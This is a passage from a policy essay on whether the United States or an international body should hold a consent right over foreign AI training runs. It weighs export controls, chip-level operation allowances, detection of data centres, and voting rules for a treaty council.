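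At present, open-weight models weaken American leverage more than foreign chips do. If Washington refused the 90-day run, the partner could download a Chinese model the same day and adapt it on the chips it already had. The adapted model would probably be less capable than the planned one, but it would be enough for many uses. Washington would have pushed an ally towards Chinese technology without preventing much.

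American threats can also extend beyond chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Such penalties would hurt a partner even if it could buy chips elsewhere. They would also cast doubt on whether the partner had freely accepted the agreement, and a government that resented the agreement would have little reason to report honestly on its companies.

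### What defenders of the idea can answer

Defenders of controls on computing can reply that nuclear inspection has never been perfect either. Ansari argues that controls should make cheating likely to be detected, as the IAEA tries to do, and that tamper-proof equipment is unnecessary. By that standard, a run of this size is a good target for controls. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer used and for how long. Some governments are starting to collect such information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

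They can also point to the supply chain. Belfield's comparison suggests that chip suppliers would find it easier to act together than nuclear suppliers did, because nuclear goods have many more manufacturers. The speed of the response in November supports him. Within days of the rule, EconoTimes reported, Nvidia had told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. In the Tarapur case, the United States had to rely on France not to undercut it.

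Chips could one day enforce consent themselves, which nuclear fuel cannot do. Ansari describes designs in which each chip has an allowance of operations and stops when it has used it up. For the partner's run, Washington could issue about 10²¹ operations per chip, enough for 30 days, and renew the allowance after the tests on days 30 and 60. If it refused, the run would stop even if the partner wanted to continue. The circuits would be small. One design needs up to 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an H100.

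But no one has built a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work had begun when he wrote, in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then. An ally would also have to accept chips in its own data centres that Washington could stop, including any that ran models for its hospitals or its army. It might well prefer slower chips under its own control.

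The defenders' case is therefore strongest for large runs by companies that want to stay on good terms with their suppliers. A consent right could slow such runs and attach conditions to them. It would do much less to constrain a developer willing to use smaller models or stolen weights.

### A second key held by an international body

So far, the United States has been both the second authority and the supplier. An international body that supplied no chips would need a different kind of agreement, even if it asked the same questions about the run.

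An international body with one threshold for everyone would count every chip in a 100,000-chip run, whether half of them were American or none, so mixed supply would no longer be a problem. It would also cover American runs, whereas a supplier's consent right leaves the supplier free to train what it likes at home. Many of the requests for approval would probably come from American companies, and the United States would have to accept the delays and foreign scrutiny that it had asked others to accept.

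The body also could not cut off the partner's chip supply itself if the partner went ahead with a run the body had refused. It could announce the breach, but only the governments that control chip production could stop further deliveries. Washington might let sales continue if it valued its relationship with the partner more than enforcing the decision. The treaty would therefore have to oblige suppliers to stop deliveries after a finding of breach, unless the members voted to excuse the breach.

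Under Belfield's proposal, suppliers would have to promise to sell chips to certified countries, as well as refuse to sell to others. Without that promise, a partner could open its data centres to inspectors and have the body approve its run, then get nothing in return because Washington refused it a licence for the chips. Belfield would also have his agency promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would offer something to countries that buy few advanced chips.

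The council that Scher and colleagues propose would need a voting rule that settles whether a run can proceed when members don't agree. If the United States and China both had to approve a run, either could delay runs by the other's allies, at a cost of about $200 million a month. If both had to object to stop a run, each could protect its own side's runs, and the council would rarely refuse one. Technical staff could instead make the first decision by a fixed date, which the council could overturn only by a large majority. But both governments would then have to let international officials make decisions about a technology that each considers vital to its security.

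Those officials would also need to see the developer's plans, its security arrangements and perhaps the model itself. A partner might show these to American officials, with whom it already shares secrets. It would be much more reluctant to show them to a staff that included Chinese and Russian citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Chip meters that reported only the number of operations would reduce this risk, but the body could not tell from that number whether the run was safe.

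If Washington kept its own consent right alongside the international one, the 90-day run would need three approvals, and each could add a delay. The partner would also reasonably ask the United States to give up its right for any run that the international body had approved. Washington would then lose the power to refuse on its own, which it has tried hardest to keep in the nuclear agreements.
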